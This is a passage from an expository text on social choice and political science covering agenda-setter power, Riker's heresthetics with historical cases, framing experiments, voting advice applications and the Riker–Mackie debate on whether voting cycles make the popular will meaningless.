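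Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more issues and Euclidean preferences, a choice is manipulable for almost every arrangement of ideal points. With three issues, the small changes from any policy other than the setter's favorite that leave her almost indifferent form a plane, and some majority nearly always wants to move in some direction on that plane. Tilting the move slightly toward the setter's ideal point makes her better off without losing the majority. With two issues, the changes form a line, where a median voter can block every move. In the two-issue case, the choice is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the region spanned by the voters' ideal points.

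Dividing money is also manipulable. Suppose the status quo gives each of three voters $30 and the setter nothing. At each step she can offer two voters a cent more than they have and take everything from the third:

| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | $30 | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| 1 | $30.01 | $30.01 | $0 | $29.98 |
| 2 | $30.02 | $0 | $0.01 | $59.97 |
| 3 | $0 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $89.97 |

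Voters who look ahead still accept the first proposal. If they refused, the setter would have time for only two steps, and voters 2 and 3 are each a cent better off after three steps than after two. Ali and colleagues show that three rounds are enough for the setter to take essentially everything under any rule that requires no more than two-thirds of the votes.

Real voters seem unlikely to give up $30 each this way. They might refuse out of resentment, or agree to reject everything. Such a pact would be hard to enforce, because the setter could always offer two of its members a little more. In a laboratory experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy (*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*) found that chairs used control of the agenda in their own favor and that other members did little to punish them. But those chairs only chose the order of a known list of proposals, and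 they often returned the support that others gave them, so a chair who tried to take everything might get a different response.

Evidence from legislatures also suggests that agenda setters have influence well short of a dictator's. Ali and colleagues cite Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler's finding that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and Alexander Fouirnaies's finding that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers.

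### Deadlines and hidden preferences

In *The Setter Model*, Howard Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process." The real-time model drops the assumption of a single offer but adds others.

One condition for this result is a fixed last round. Ali and colleagues compare their result with models by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which the setter can revise policy indefinitely. Without a last round, the setter in the four-option example gets only b. The voters know that if they accepted a, she would then propose d and win. Because a majority prefers b to d, they accept neither a nor d once b is in force. With a deadline, she can offer a in the last round, when voters don't have to worry about a later proposal. She therefore has a reason to create a deadline, perhaps by declaring a crisis or by tying her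 proposal to a bill that has to pass by a certain date.

The setter also has to know what voters want. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies a setter who doesn't know this but can make another proposal after a rejection. Suppose the fallback budget is 0 and a single voter, whose ideal budget is either 5 or 2, decides. A setter who knew the voter's ideal could get 10 if it was 5, or 4 if it was 2. A setter who doesn't know might start high and come down, but a patient voter with an ideal of 5 can wait for the offer of 4. That voter likes 6 exactly as much as 4, so the setter can't get more than about 6.

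This protection is unreliable, however. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) studies the same problem with one voter, and Evdokimov reports that in some equilibria the setter starts low, raises her offers and does almost as well as if she could commit to a plan. Committees may have even less protection. Evdokimov finds that when approval takes at least two votes and the members are equally well informed, the setter can, in her best equilibrium, do as well as if she had known their preferences all along.

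### Competing proposers

If a rival can put a budget of 5 on the ballot, the superintendent's proposal of 8 loses to it. But the effect of competition depends on the rules for making proposals. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo study a process in which members take turns making proposals and each successful proposal replaces the last. They show that if enough people get a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator in many problems about distributing benefits.

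Choosing proposers at random works better on a single issue. Gersbach's *Propose or Vote* (2025) summarizes the main result of *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024): proposers picked at random over successive rounds have an incentive to propose the Condorcet winner. The laboratory committees that Bianco, Lynch and colleagues ran also had random proposers, and they usually chose central outcomes even with two issues. Those committees had no known last proposer, so the experiments did not test whether proposing last gives special power.

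Under Gersbach's own procedure, each member chooses between proposing and voting. Two of the proposals, picked at random, then go to a vote. With an odd number of members on a line, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes and gets their ideal point. With an even number, open entry can produce an extreme outcome. Suppose four members have ideal points at −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two extreme members propose their own ideal points, the two moderates split their votes and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. Neither moderate gains by making a proposal, because that would leave the moderate on the other side as the only voter.

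### Open amendment and citizens' initiatives

Amendments from the floor remove most of the superintendent's power. If she proposes 8, somebody can move to change it to 5, and 5 beats the fallback of 2. She keeps only the power to block, which is useful when the fallback is above the median. The committees in Fiorina and Plott's experiments worked under such an open rule and chose central outcomes even when there was no core.

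A government may be able to avoid amendments by changing what happens if its bill is rejected. In 1995 members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the prime minister's budget. He made the vote on the budget a vote of confidence, so that rejecting it would have brought down the government. The budget passed without the amendments.

Citizens' initiatives get around a legislature's power to block proposals. Suppose the legislature wants a budget of 10 and protects an existing budget of 7 by never putting it to a vote. A group that wants a budget of 1 collects enough signatures to force a referendum. It proposes 3 rather than the median voter's ideal of 5, because that voter will accept anything down to 3 over the existing budget. The group has become a setter itself, and the new budget is as far below the median voter's ideal as the old one was above it. Romer and Rosenthal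 (1978) noted that their model suits California-style initiatives, because putting another proposal on the ballot is expensive. Lupia (1992) identifies conditions under which initiatives serve the majority and others under which they serve well-organized minorities.

The threat of an initiative may help the median voter more than an actual initiative. If the legislature expects the group to act, it does best to set the budget at 5 in advance, because any higher budget would lead to an initiative that cut it below 5.

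Matsusaka's *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative* examined thirty years of data and found that US states with initiatives spent about $83 less per person, or 4%, than states without them. This could be because legislatures would otherwise spend more than the median voter wants, or because organized opponents of taxes use initiatives to push spending below that level. Spending figures alone can't distinguish the two.

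## Changing the outcome by adding or reframing an issue

The agenda setters described so far choose among options on issues already under discussion. Someone who is losing on those issues can try to bring in another one. William Riker, who studied such tactics, coined the word *heresthetics* for the skill of arranging a choice so that one wins without changing anyone's preferences. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker 1984) contrasts this skill with rhetoric, which converts people by argument, and describes heresthetics as "structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly."

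Riker's 1986 book of case studies, *The Art of Political Manipulation*, covers three kinds of tactic: controlling the agenda, voting strategically, and changing the dimensions of a choice, meaning the issues on which people compare the options. Changing the dimensions requires the least formal power, because anyone who can get a hearing can raise an issue.

### How a new issue unseats a winner

Suppose three voters have ideal points at 0, 2 and 4 on a single issue. The median, 2, beats every alternative in a majority vote. Then a second issue comes up, on which the middle voter wants a change of 3 and the other two want no change. The ideal points are now (0, 0), (2, 3) and (4, 0), and the old winner is (2, 0). Someone proposes (1.5, 0.3) against it.

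| Voter's ideal point | Distance to (2, 0) | Distance to (1.5, 0.3) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.53 | The proposal |
| (2, 3) | 3.00 | 2.75 | The proposal |
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 2.52 | The old winner |

The proposal wins by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their mind about the original issue. The voter at (0, 0) gets a better result on that issue, and the middle voter gets a small gain on the new one in return. The voter at (0, 0) could ask for much more, since (0.35, 0.52) also beats (2, 0) and is only about 0.6 from (0, 0). But the voter at (4, 0) can then win the middle voter back by offering (3.6, 0.6), so raising the new issue breaks up the old majority without settling who gains from it.

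The tactic works only if the new issue cuts across the old one. If the voters' positions on the new issue had been 0, 3 and 6, all three ideal points would lie on one line, and (2, 3) would beat every alternative, leaving the outcome on the original issue at 2.

Voters also have to care about the new issue. If it mattered a tenth as much to them, we could shrink that axis to match, which would put the middle voter at (2, 0.3). Any policy that beats (2, 0) would then be within 0.3 of 2 on the original issue.

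Finally, the rules must allow a proposal that changes both issues at once. If the group votes on each issue separately, the medians are 2 and 0, so the old winner still wins. Fixed jurisdictions protect a policy by keeping the votes separate.

The same picture helps distinguish heresthetics from persuasion and framing. Persuasion moves voters' ideal points. If a speech shifts the middle voter from 2 to 1.5 on the original issue, 1.5 becomes the new winner and is just as stable as the old one. Framing, in the sense most political scientists use, changes how much weight people give to considerations they already have.

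Adding an issue is hard to distinguish from framing, because voters start to give some weight to an issue they used to ignore. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) describes the tactic as reframing a policy to tap into latent attitudes. Heresthetics and persuasion are easier to tell apart in theory, but a historian can rarely tell whether a speaker activated an old concern or created a new one.

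### Choosing a president in 1787

Riker's 1984 article describes how the US Constitutional Convention chose a method for electing the president. Each state delegation had one vote. Virginia's opening plan gave the choice to the national legislature, and the delegates approved this by eight states to two. Its opponents, led by Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania, wanted a president who did not depend on the legislature. Many of them favored some kind of popular election, but Riker estimates that at most 20 of the 42 delegates then in Philadelphia ever supported one.

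On July 17 the opponents tried strategic voting. The Convention had just removed a ban on second terms, and James McClurg of Virginia moved to let the president serve "during good behavior," which in practice meant for life. The motion lost by only six states to four. James Madison wrote that many of its supporters mainly wanted to alarm those who favored election by the legislature. The argument was that a president who needed the legislature for reelection would scheme to win its favor, and that only a single term or something close to monarchy could prevent this. Riker calculates that at least six delegates voted against their real preferences. He suspects that Morris planned the sequence of motions but admits he cannot verify it.

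John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favored election by the legislature, introduced the issue that changed the outcome. On August 24 he moved that the two houses vote together in a joint ballot. This would have let the large states outvote the small ones, which had won equal representation in the Senate a month earlier. The motion passed by seven states to four, but it turned a dispute about the presidency into one between large and small states. A vote later that day on using electors ended in a four–four tie with two delegations divided, and the question eventually went to a committee on which Morris and his allies were strong.

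The committee invented the electoral college. Small states got more electors than their populations justified, and distant states could have their electors meet at home instead of paying for a long trip. The legislature had no part if one candidate won a majority of the electors. The Convention approved the plan by nine states to two.

Riker also finds a cycle in the roll calls, but one of its three links is a tie, which doesn't complete a majority cycle. Election by the legislature without a joint ballot beat electors in July, the version with a joint ballot beat the one without in August, and electors tied with the joint ballot. Taken at face value, these votes make the joint ballot unbeaten. They were also a month apart, and some delegates had gone home in between. The case is a convincing record of people inventing options and linking issues, but a much less convincing example of a cycle.

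### Slavery and the party system

Riker's most ambitious case covers forty years of American politics. Gerry Mackie sets out the argument before attacking it in the chapter on Lincoln's election in his 2003 book *Democracy Defended*. In Riker's account, the main division between the parties was economic, and the agrarian Democrats usually beat the commercial Whigs. Democratic leaders had suppressed the slavery issue with the Missouri Compromise of 1820, because both parties had supporters in the North and the South. The northern Whigs, who kept losing on economics, looked for an issue that would split the Democrats, and found slavery. They correspond to the voter at (0, 0) in the three-voter example.

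The first test was the Wilmot Proviso, an amendment proposed in the House in 1846 after President James Polk asked Congress for money to help him acquire land from Mexico. The amendment would have banned slavery in that land. Riker claimed that House members' preferences formed a cycle among no money, the money alone, and the money with the ban. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie (2003) replies that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that correcting the error removes the cycle. Mackie attributes the initial failure of Polk's request to "mischiefs and blunders" rather than to any deep instability.

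A misread vote is a serious problem for the claimed cycle, but Riker could still be right that a new issue was dividing the Democrats. His account of a Whig plot to raise it is harder to defend, because northern Democrats moved the proviso. The losing side may have exploited the slavery issue, but it didn't have to invent it. DeWitt and Schwartz point out in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America* that Congress had to organize and govern land acquired through the Louisiana Purchase and later from Mexico, and that settlers moving west made it impossible to postpone the question of slavery forever.

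### Lincoln's question at Freeport

In 1858 Abraham Lincoln was trying to take Stephen Douglas's seat in the US Senate. Douglas, an Illinois Democrat, wanted settlers in each territory to decide whether to allow slavery. The Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case a year earlier that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. At a debate in Freeport on August 27, Lincoln asked whether the people of a territory had any lawful way to keep slavery out before statehood. Douglas would lose support in Illinois if he said no, and in the South, which he needed to become president, if he said yes. He said yes and kept his Senate seat. In 1860 the Democrats split between Douglas and John Breckinridge, a Southerner, and Lincoln became president.

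For Riker this was heresthetics at its best, because the question hurt Douglas whichever way he answered. The best-known evidence that Lincoln was looking ahead to 1860 is a recollection by his law partner, William Herndon, which may have been embellished in hindsight. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858* quotes Herndon as saying that Lincoln's friends objected to the questions beforehand, and notes that people have read Lincoln's reply as an admission that he would lose the Senate race but win the presidency.

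It is also unclear whether Douglas's answer did much damage. He had already said much the same in public, including in a speech at Bloomington that July. Many Southern Democrats had turned against him months earlier, when he opposed admitting Kansas under a proslavery constitution.

The split may not have decided the 1860 election either. Lincoln won outright majorities in states with 169 electoral votes, more than the 152 he needed. He would have won even if everyone who voted against him had supported a single opponent, although a united Democratic Party might have attracted some of his own voters.

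Riker also estimated how the whole electorate would have ranked the four candidates and found a cycle among the top three. In *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie instead finds that Douglas wins every pairwise comparison, as well as the Borda count and three other voting rules. Voters didn't rank the candidates in 1860, so both results depend on guesses about their second choices.

Schofield (2003), in *Constitutional Quandaries and Critical Elections*, accepts that a second dimension appeared in 1860 but objects that Riker doesn't explain why slavery became so important then. In his account, Lincoln convinced northern workers and farmers that the Dred Scott ruling revealed a Southern plan to extend slavery to the free states. Lincoln's argument changed people's beliefs, so by Riker's definition it was rhetoric, even though it created a new line of conflict. Schofield's account seems a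 better explanation than one clever question, because it covers voters as well as party leaders.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted it by 225 votes to 192 and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

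In his first account of the case, Riker offered two explanations. Both are easier to follow with three simplified blocs, any two of which form a majority.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats | Aid without the ban | No aid | Aid with the ban |
| Supporters of aid and desegregation | Aid with the ban | Aid without the ban | No aid |
| Opponents of aid, if there was a cycle | No aid | Aid with the ban | Aid without the ban |
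| Opponents of aid, if they voted strategically | No aid | Aid without the ban | Aid with the ban |

With the third row, aid with the ban beats aid without it, no aid beats aid with the ban, and aid without the ban beats no aid. With the fourth row, aid without the ban is the Condorcet winner, but its opponents defeat it by voting for an amendment they dislike. Both rows produce the same results in the two roll calls, so we can't use those results to determine which explanation is right.

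If the opponents were voting strategically, the supporters of desegregation could have stopped them and kept the school aid by voting against Powell's amendment. They should have seen the danger, since *The Powell Amendment*, a commentary from March 1956, warned that the amendment would probably kill any chance of school aid, though it expected the defeat to come from Southern senators. In a later version of the case, Riker no longer described a cycle and argued that these members could not risk voting against desegregation because their constituents would not have understood.

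Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, answers this effectively. The same issue came up again in 1957, and members who had voted for the desegregation amendment in 1956 voted strategically against it. If their constituents had really left them no choice, they should not have been able to do this.

Members may have miscalculated in 1956 and learned from it, as participants in Eckel and Holt's committee experiments learned to vote strategically after watching an agenda play out. That would fit both votes, and the amendment could then have killed the bill in 1956 without a cycle or irrational constituents. This explanation still assumes that a majority of the House wanted school aid without the ban, and the House never held a final vote on that version in 1956. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers offered another reconstruction in 1990, and John Gilmour titled a 2001 article on the case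 "The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary."

### What is left of Riker's argument

Reviewers of Mackie's book mostly accepted its history but disagreed about what followed from it. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, calls the book a powerful indictment of scholars for repeating poorly supported claims that suit a prevailing opinion, but finds it less convincing on why Riker's theory might be wrong. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, supposes for the sake of argument that Mackie has disproved every alleged cycle in the history of Congress. He argues that the theory could still hold, just as a theory that obesity causes heart attacks would survive the discovery that its author's own patients had not had them. He also argues that Congress is a bad place to look for cycles because two parties and a series of yes-or-no votes conceal them.

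Levmore expects cycles to be common in families, classrooms and elections with many candidates, but Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in elections. One of Levmore's own examples shows agenda control without a cycle. He suggests that in 2004 John McCain could have beaten both George W. Bush and John Kerry. If so, McCain was the Condorcet winner among the three, but the parties kept him off the ballot.

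Levmore is more persuasive about how to break up a majority. Suppose a group is about to give Egypt a billion dollars in aid, and Egypt would beat Greece and Turkey in pairwise votes. An opponent can propose the same aid on the condition that Egypt spend it in the United States. If the majority holds together, the opponent can keep changing the proposal, perhaps by raising the aid to 1.2 billion dollars or adding a condition about fighting terrorism, until the majority splits. Mackie regards cycles over such details as mostly harmless. Levmore answers that the extra 200 million dollars matters to people whose own program loses its funding to pay for it.

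Riker's sweeping conclusions about democracy depended heavily on the cycles in his cases, but heresthetics depends on them less. A new issue can change the result without leaving a cycle in the roll calls, as the electoral college did, and an amendment can defeat a Condorcet winner if enough people vote strategically. It is hard to establish from the historical record what would have happened if nobody had raised the issue. Experiments can establish this, at least for individual opinions.

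### Changing the wording

Classical voting theory treats preferences as fixed inputs, but Flanigan and Volić point out that campaigns, the media and discussion help to form them. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous experiment on how wording affects choices. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain program got 72% support. Another group saw the same programs described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain one, under which 400 people would die.

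A committee of these respondents would have adopted a different program depending on who wrote the ballot, even though there was no cycle and no order of votes to manipulate.

The effect is real but probably smaller than first reported. A large replication project in 2014 repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. The descriptions also may not be equivalent. David Mandel argued the same year that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and he found that the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly."

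Each side in a political argument usually emphasizes a different consideration, rather than offering an equivalent description of the same choice. This is closer to what Riker meant by changing the dimensions. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. Support was 85% when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech and 45% when it began with the risk of violence, so the majority again changed sides.

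In most of these experiments each person hears only one frame, but in politics opponents usually offer a competing one. Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both frames were more likely to choose the side that matched their general values. In a 2004 article, *Political Preference Formation*, James Druckman tested the effect of competing frames with problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. The wording strongly affected people who saw one version and answered alone. The effect shrank sharply, and often disappeared, when people also saw the opposite wording or talked with others who had seen it. Discussion among people who had all seen the same version reduced the effect less.

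Druckman and Kjersten Nelson got a similar result with newspaper articles about campaign finance reform. Some articles stressed free speech, and others stressed the influence of special interests. The effect disappeared when people who had read different articles talked to each other. Even among people who didn't discuss the articles, it was gone ten days later.

Competition between frames therefore works much like competition between proposers, and a frame influences people much less when they also hear the alternative. But somebody has to present that alternative, and a voter filling in a questionnaire alone sees only one wording and one list of questions.

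### Which questions a voting advice site asks

Voting advice applications are websites that ask people whether they agree with a series of political statements and show which parties gave the most similar answers. Germans used the best-known one, the Wahl-O-Mat, more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election. Whoever chooses the statements decides which issues users compare the parties on.

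Suppose a user agrees with party X on statements 1 to 4 and with party Y on statements 3 to 6. A site that uses only statements 1, 2 and 3 recommends X, by three matches to one, while a site that uses only 4, 5 and 6 recommends Y by the same score. The user's opinions and the parties' positions are the same in both cases.

In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (2009), Stefaan Walgrave, Michiel Nuytemans and Koen Pepermans measured how much the choice of statements changes the advice a voting aid site gives. They took Belgian voters' answers to a longer list of statements and simulated 500,000 versions of a site, each with a different random set of 36. The selection had a considerable effect on the advice, and some sets clearly favored particular parties. A designer who chose statements to help one party could presumably help it more than a random set did. Asking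 more questions reduces the role of chance but can't remove the problem, because there is no neutral list of all political issues to draw from.

Smartvote, a Swiss site, offers a full questionnaire and a shorter one. Using its data, Fynn Bachmann, Cristina Sarasua and Abraham Bernstein reported in 2024 that the short version's recommendations matched those of the full version less than 40% of the time. When an algorithm chose each question based on the user's earlier answers, accuracy rose to 74% with the same number of questions. So a better choice of questions can recover much of what a short list loses, if one accepts the full questionnaire as the standard, although somebody chose its questions too.

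Wording also matters on these sites. Bregje Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of statements on a site for a Dutch municipal election, with 31,112 users, and found that answers depended on whether a statement was phrased positively or negatively.

A different recommendation may not change a person's vote, because many people use the sites to confirm a choice they have already made. A 2021 meta-analysis by Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz found that using the sites was associated with changes in vote choice, but the evidence was weaker in randomized experiments than in surveys. In surveys, the people who use the sites may be the ones who were undecided to begin with.

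## Does instability make the popular will meaningless?

If the winner can depend on the agenda, voters' tactics or the issue somebody raised last, it is unclear whether a vote shows what the people want. Riker argued in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism* that it doesn't, and many political scientists came to agree. Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, describes the view that democracy is "chaotic, arbitrary, meaningless, and impossible" as the main intellectual trend in American political science.

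Riker used *populism* to mean a theory of voting rather than a style of politics. Populists in his sense believe that policy should be whatever the people as a body want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist political choices are meaningless*, he used *liberalism* for any democratic system that does not treat the will of the people as sacrosanct.

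His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Fair voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and no rule is clearly the right one.
2. Even if everyone accepts majority rule, the majorities may form a cycle. The group may not notice, because it rarely votes on every pair of options.
3. People can manipulate the result by controlling the agenda or voting strategically, and observers can't tell when they have done so.
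4. So a result can't be read as what the people want, and populism has nothing to tell governments to obey.
5. Voting is still useful as a way to remove officials.

*Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes Riker's conclusion that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty." In Riker's view, liberal democracy instead offers "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto."

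Riker also opposed the institutions he associated with populism, such as push-button votes on legislation and citizens' juries that would instruct Congress. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he called constitutional limits on government the main defense against populist excesses. He thought wider knowledge of social choice theory would also help, but expected it to take generations to spread.

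### Do fair rules disagree?

Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, gives an example with 100 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Each candidate wins under at least one rule in common use. A wins under plurality rule because it has the most first-place votes. B wins the Borda count with 125 points, against 95 for C and 80 for A, and is also the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B first and then elects C over A by 60 votes to 40.

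As Dowding explains Riker's reasoning, we have no obvious intuitions about which rule is best, so every result is arbitrary. But A is a bad choice here by a standard most people would recognize, since 60 of the 100 voters rank A last. The choice between B and C is harder because B beats C by 65 to 35, but only 25 voters rank B first. The voters' preferences are therefore not meaningless, since they give strong grounds for rejecting A and weaker grounds for choosing between B and C.

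Mackie's main reply is that the common voting rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree on real preferences. He seems to be right about rules that use full rankings, because Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting picked the same winner in over 99% of the elections Flanigan and Volić describe. Counting only first choices is less reliable, since the Condorcet winner in the 2017 Dutch survey came fourth on first choices.

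Voting rules are also least likely to agree when there is a cycle. Mackie suggests that a group could then use a rule such as the Borda count. Patty and Penn (2015) object in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* that choosing the rule then amounts to choosing the outcome. In the four-option profile, for instance, the Borda count picks c and Slater's rule picks b.

### Cycles that nobody notices

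The group in the three-voter cycle can vote between A and B, then between A and C, and adopt C without learning that a majority prefers B to C.

This worry is mostly hypothetical in national elections, because Barbaro and Kurella found no robust cycle in any of the 253 elections they studied. Ingham accepts that such studies are informative about short lists of candidates, but points out that governments often choose from a continuous range of options. No survey can cover every possible budget, for example, and the theorems suggest that such choices rarely have a Condorcet winner.

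He also argues that Mackie misreads the laboratory evidence. Mackie says that stable, central outcomes in committee experiments falsify the predictions of the instability theorems. But the theorems are about preference cycles, not voting cycles, so a committee that settles on one policy doesn't contradict them.

Some philosophers hope that discussion will remove cycles by getting people to agree on what they disagree about. Ingham replies that if there are two or more issues, agreeing on what they are isn't enough, and people would have to agree that only one matters. Cynthia Farrar and her coauthors found that discussion brought preferences closer to being single-peaked, but the group in their experiment had a Condorcet winner before the discussion began. Repeating the experiment with a group that started without one would be more informative.

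In *Democracy and social choice*, Coleman and Ferejohn (1986) gave a reply to Riker that works even if cycles are common. As Patty and Penn summarize it, Riker was wrong to conclude that all populist procedures give arbitrary outcomes, because institutions can greatly narrow the range of possible results. Competition and the geometry of preferences can do the same. Levmore answers that outcomes are still arbitrary if a group must use undemocratic or unappealing means to settle on one.

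Preferences can rule out most policies without selecting one of those that remain. All three members of the town council prefer the draft budget (1, 1) to (3, 11), so in a clear sense the council doesn't want (3, 11). But whether it ends up at (0, 0) or (2, 2) depends on how somebody defined the issues.

A claim about a single comparison also makes sense whether or not there is a cycle. Ingham mentions that Spain supported the US invasion of Iraq although a large majority of its citizens were opposed. It is meaningful to say that most Spaniards preferred staying out to taking part. Riker's argument casts doubt only on the further claim that one policy, out of everything Spain could have done, was what the people wanted.

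### Manipulation that nobody can detect

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, supports Riker's point about manipulation. It covers voting rules that accept any rankings, always pick one winner, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless the winner is always one particular voter's favorite, some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

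Riker went much further, writing that even "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted in Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*). The post criticizes him for treating a hypothetical possibility as a fact and for showing little interest in research on public opinion.

Mackie points out that even if any given vote could have been manipulated without anyone finding out, it doesn't follow that all of them could have been. Shopkeepers can't spot every forged banknote, but they still accept money because they have a rough idea of how many forgeries there are.

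This reply works only if manipulation is fairly rare or there is independent evidence about preferences. Both conditions are partly met. Studies of legislatures have found little strategic voting, and surveys ask people what they think of the parties when their answers don't affect the outcome. Riker's argument is stronger for individual decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a majority of the US House wanted school aid without a ban on segregation in 1956, and more theory is unlikely to settle the question.

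### Is removing officials any less arbitrary?

Riker's liberalism relies on elections to remove officials. But if we can't infer what voters want from the result of a vote, we can't infer from an election that they wanted an official gone. Coleman and Ferejohn also objected that Riker gave no theoretical reason to expect the limits on government he favored to produce less arbitrary results.

He could have defended a narrower position, limited to votes on whether to keep or dismiss one official. Such a vote has only two options, so it can't produce a cycle, and May's theorem singles out majority rule as the fair way to decide it. But most elections also choose a replacement, often from several candidates, and then the earlier problems return.

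Ingham raises a deeper objection, that the power to remove officials may be worth very little. Riker requires only that removal be possible. If an incumbent lost only when a challenger won a majority and a hundred dice all came up six, removal would be possible, but no politician would worry about it. Riker could instead require that a majority always be able to remove an official. Ingham then imagines a country where only members of a privileged class run for office, all with the same unpopular policies. Voters can replace any official, but doing so doesn't change what the government does.

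To explain what is wrong with that country, we have to say that its officials don't respond to what citizens want, and Riker considered that kind of statement empty. The statement is also hard to make precise. Ingham shows that any rule for responding to preferences that also covers profiles without a Condorcet winner has at least one of three defects: it treats citizens unequally, it sometimes picks a policy when everyone prefers another, or it sometimes abandons a policy because that policy became more popular.

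Ingham concludes that Riker's argument, if sound, supports direct democracy. He compares citizens to people in a taxi. Members of an assembly that votes on laws are like the driver, who controls the car even if inconsistent preferences make him drive in circles. Citizens who only elect legislators are like a passenger, who controls where the taxi goes only if the driver would take him wherever he wanted, a condition that means little if the passenger has no consistent wish.

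But voters who have direct control can still end up worse off. In the model by Ali and colleagues, an agenda setter leads three voters from c to d, which all three like less. Any two of them could have blocked any of her proposals, so they had control in Ingham's sense throughout. Ingham grants that this kind of control might not be desirable, and suggests that people may value it because everyone has an equal share of it.

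The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a different conclusion from a related problem, the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a three-member assembly will build a bridge only if it is both necessary and affordable. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is only necessary, and the third thinks it is only affordable. A majority thinks the bridge is necessary and a majority thinks it is affordable, but a majority also opposes building it. Pettit thinks such inconsistencies are a special problem for direct democracy on Rousseau's model.

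### Nicholas Miller's case for cycles

In 1983 Nicholas Miller argued that cycles are good for democracy. He started from the pluralist theory that a society is more stable when its divisions cut across each other. If people who disagree about religion often agree about taxes, the same group doesn't lose every time. Miller added that preferences of this kind are likely to produce cycles, and that cycles give losers another reason to accept defeat. Some majority always prefers another policy to the one that won, so people who lost may win on the same issue later, even if nobody changes their mind.

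Miller's *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992) proves that if the majority relation contains a cycle, no voter is on the winning side in every pairwise vote, and none is on the losing side in every one. The proof assumes an odd number of voters and no indifference. If a voter always won or always lost, the majority relation would be the same as that voter's ranking or the reverse of it, and so couldn't contain a cycle.

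This benefit can also arise without a cycle. In Miller's example, three voters rank four options x ≻ v ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ v ≻ x ≻ z, and z ≻ v ≻ y ≻ x. Everyone's second choice, v, is the Condorcet winner, and the majority relation is the ranking v ≻ y ≻ x ≻ z. Yet each voter wins some pairwise votes and loses others. Miller also doubts that it matters much politically whether a voter wins every pairwise vote, because a median voter can lose a few and still get the policy they like best.

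The most obvious drawback of cycles is that they make winners insecure for the same reason that they give losers hope. A policy that takes decades to deliver its benefits, such as a pension system, is hard to run if a new majority may overturn it at any time. Mackie adds that if any minority could win, outcomes would often be extreme and unpopular, which would anger more people than it reassured. Miller had anticipated this objection and replied that strategic voters and competition keep outcomes near the center. Mackie answers that almost no minority far from the center could then win, so Miller can't claim both that outcomes stay near the center and that any minority can hope to win.

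Mackie's objection seems right for groups with extreme views. It is weaker for disputes among moderates or over how to divide money, where a central outcome can still give a third of the voters nothing while leaving them a real chance of joining the next majority.

Majorities can also change without a cycle. Mackie imagines five voters arranged like the five dots on a die. The central voter can form a majority with any two of the other four. All six of these coalitions would choose the same central policy.

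Miller's argument probably does little to explain why people accept losing national elections, because cycles among parties are so rare. Parties may alternate in office because voters change their minds or judge one of them incompetent. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, suggest that people also care about the decision process itself, including whether it seems fair. That could keep losers loyal even when they have no prospect of winning.

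The argument also assumes that losers can get a new proposal onto the agenda. An agenda setter who can keep the issue closed can turn a temporary loss into a permanent one. Anthony McGann, who also thinks that cycles strengthen democracy, is suspicious of institutions that limit cycles, since such institutions favor some people and outcomes over others. In his view, the prospect of being overturned gives winners a reason to compromise and compensate the losers.

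### Giving reasons for a choice

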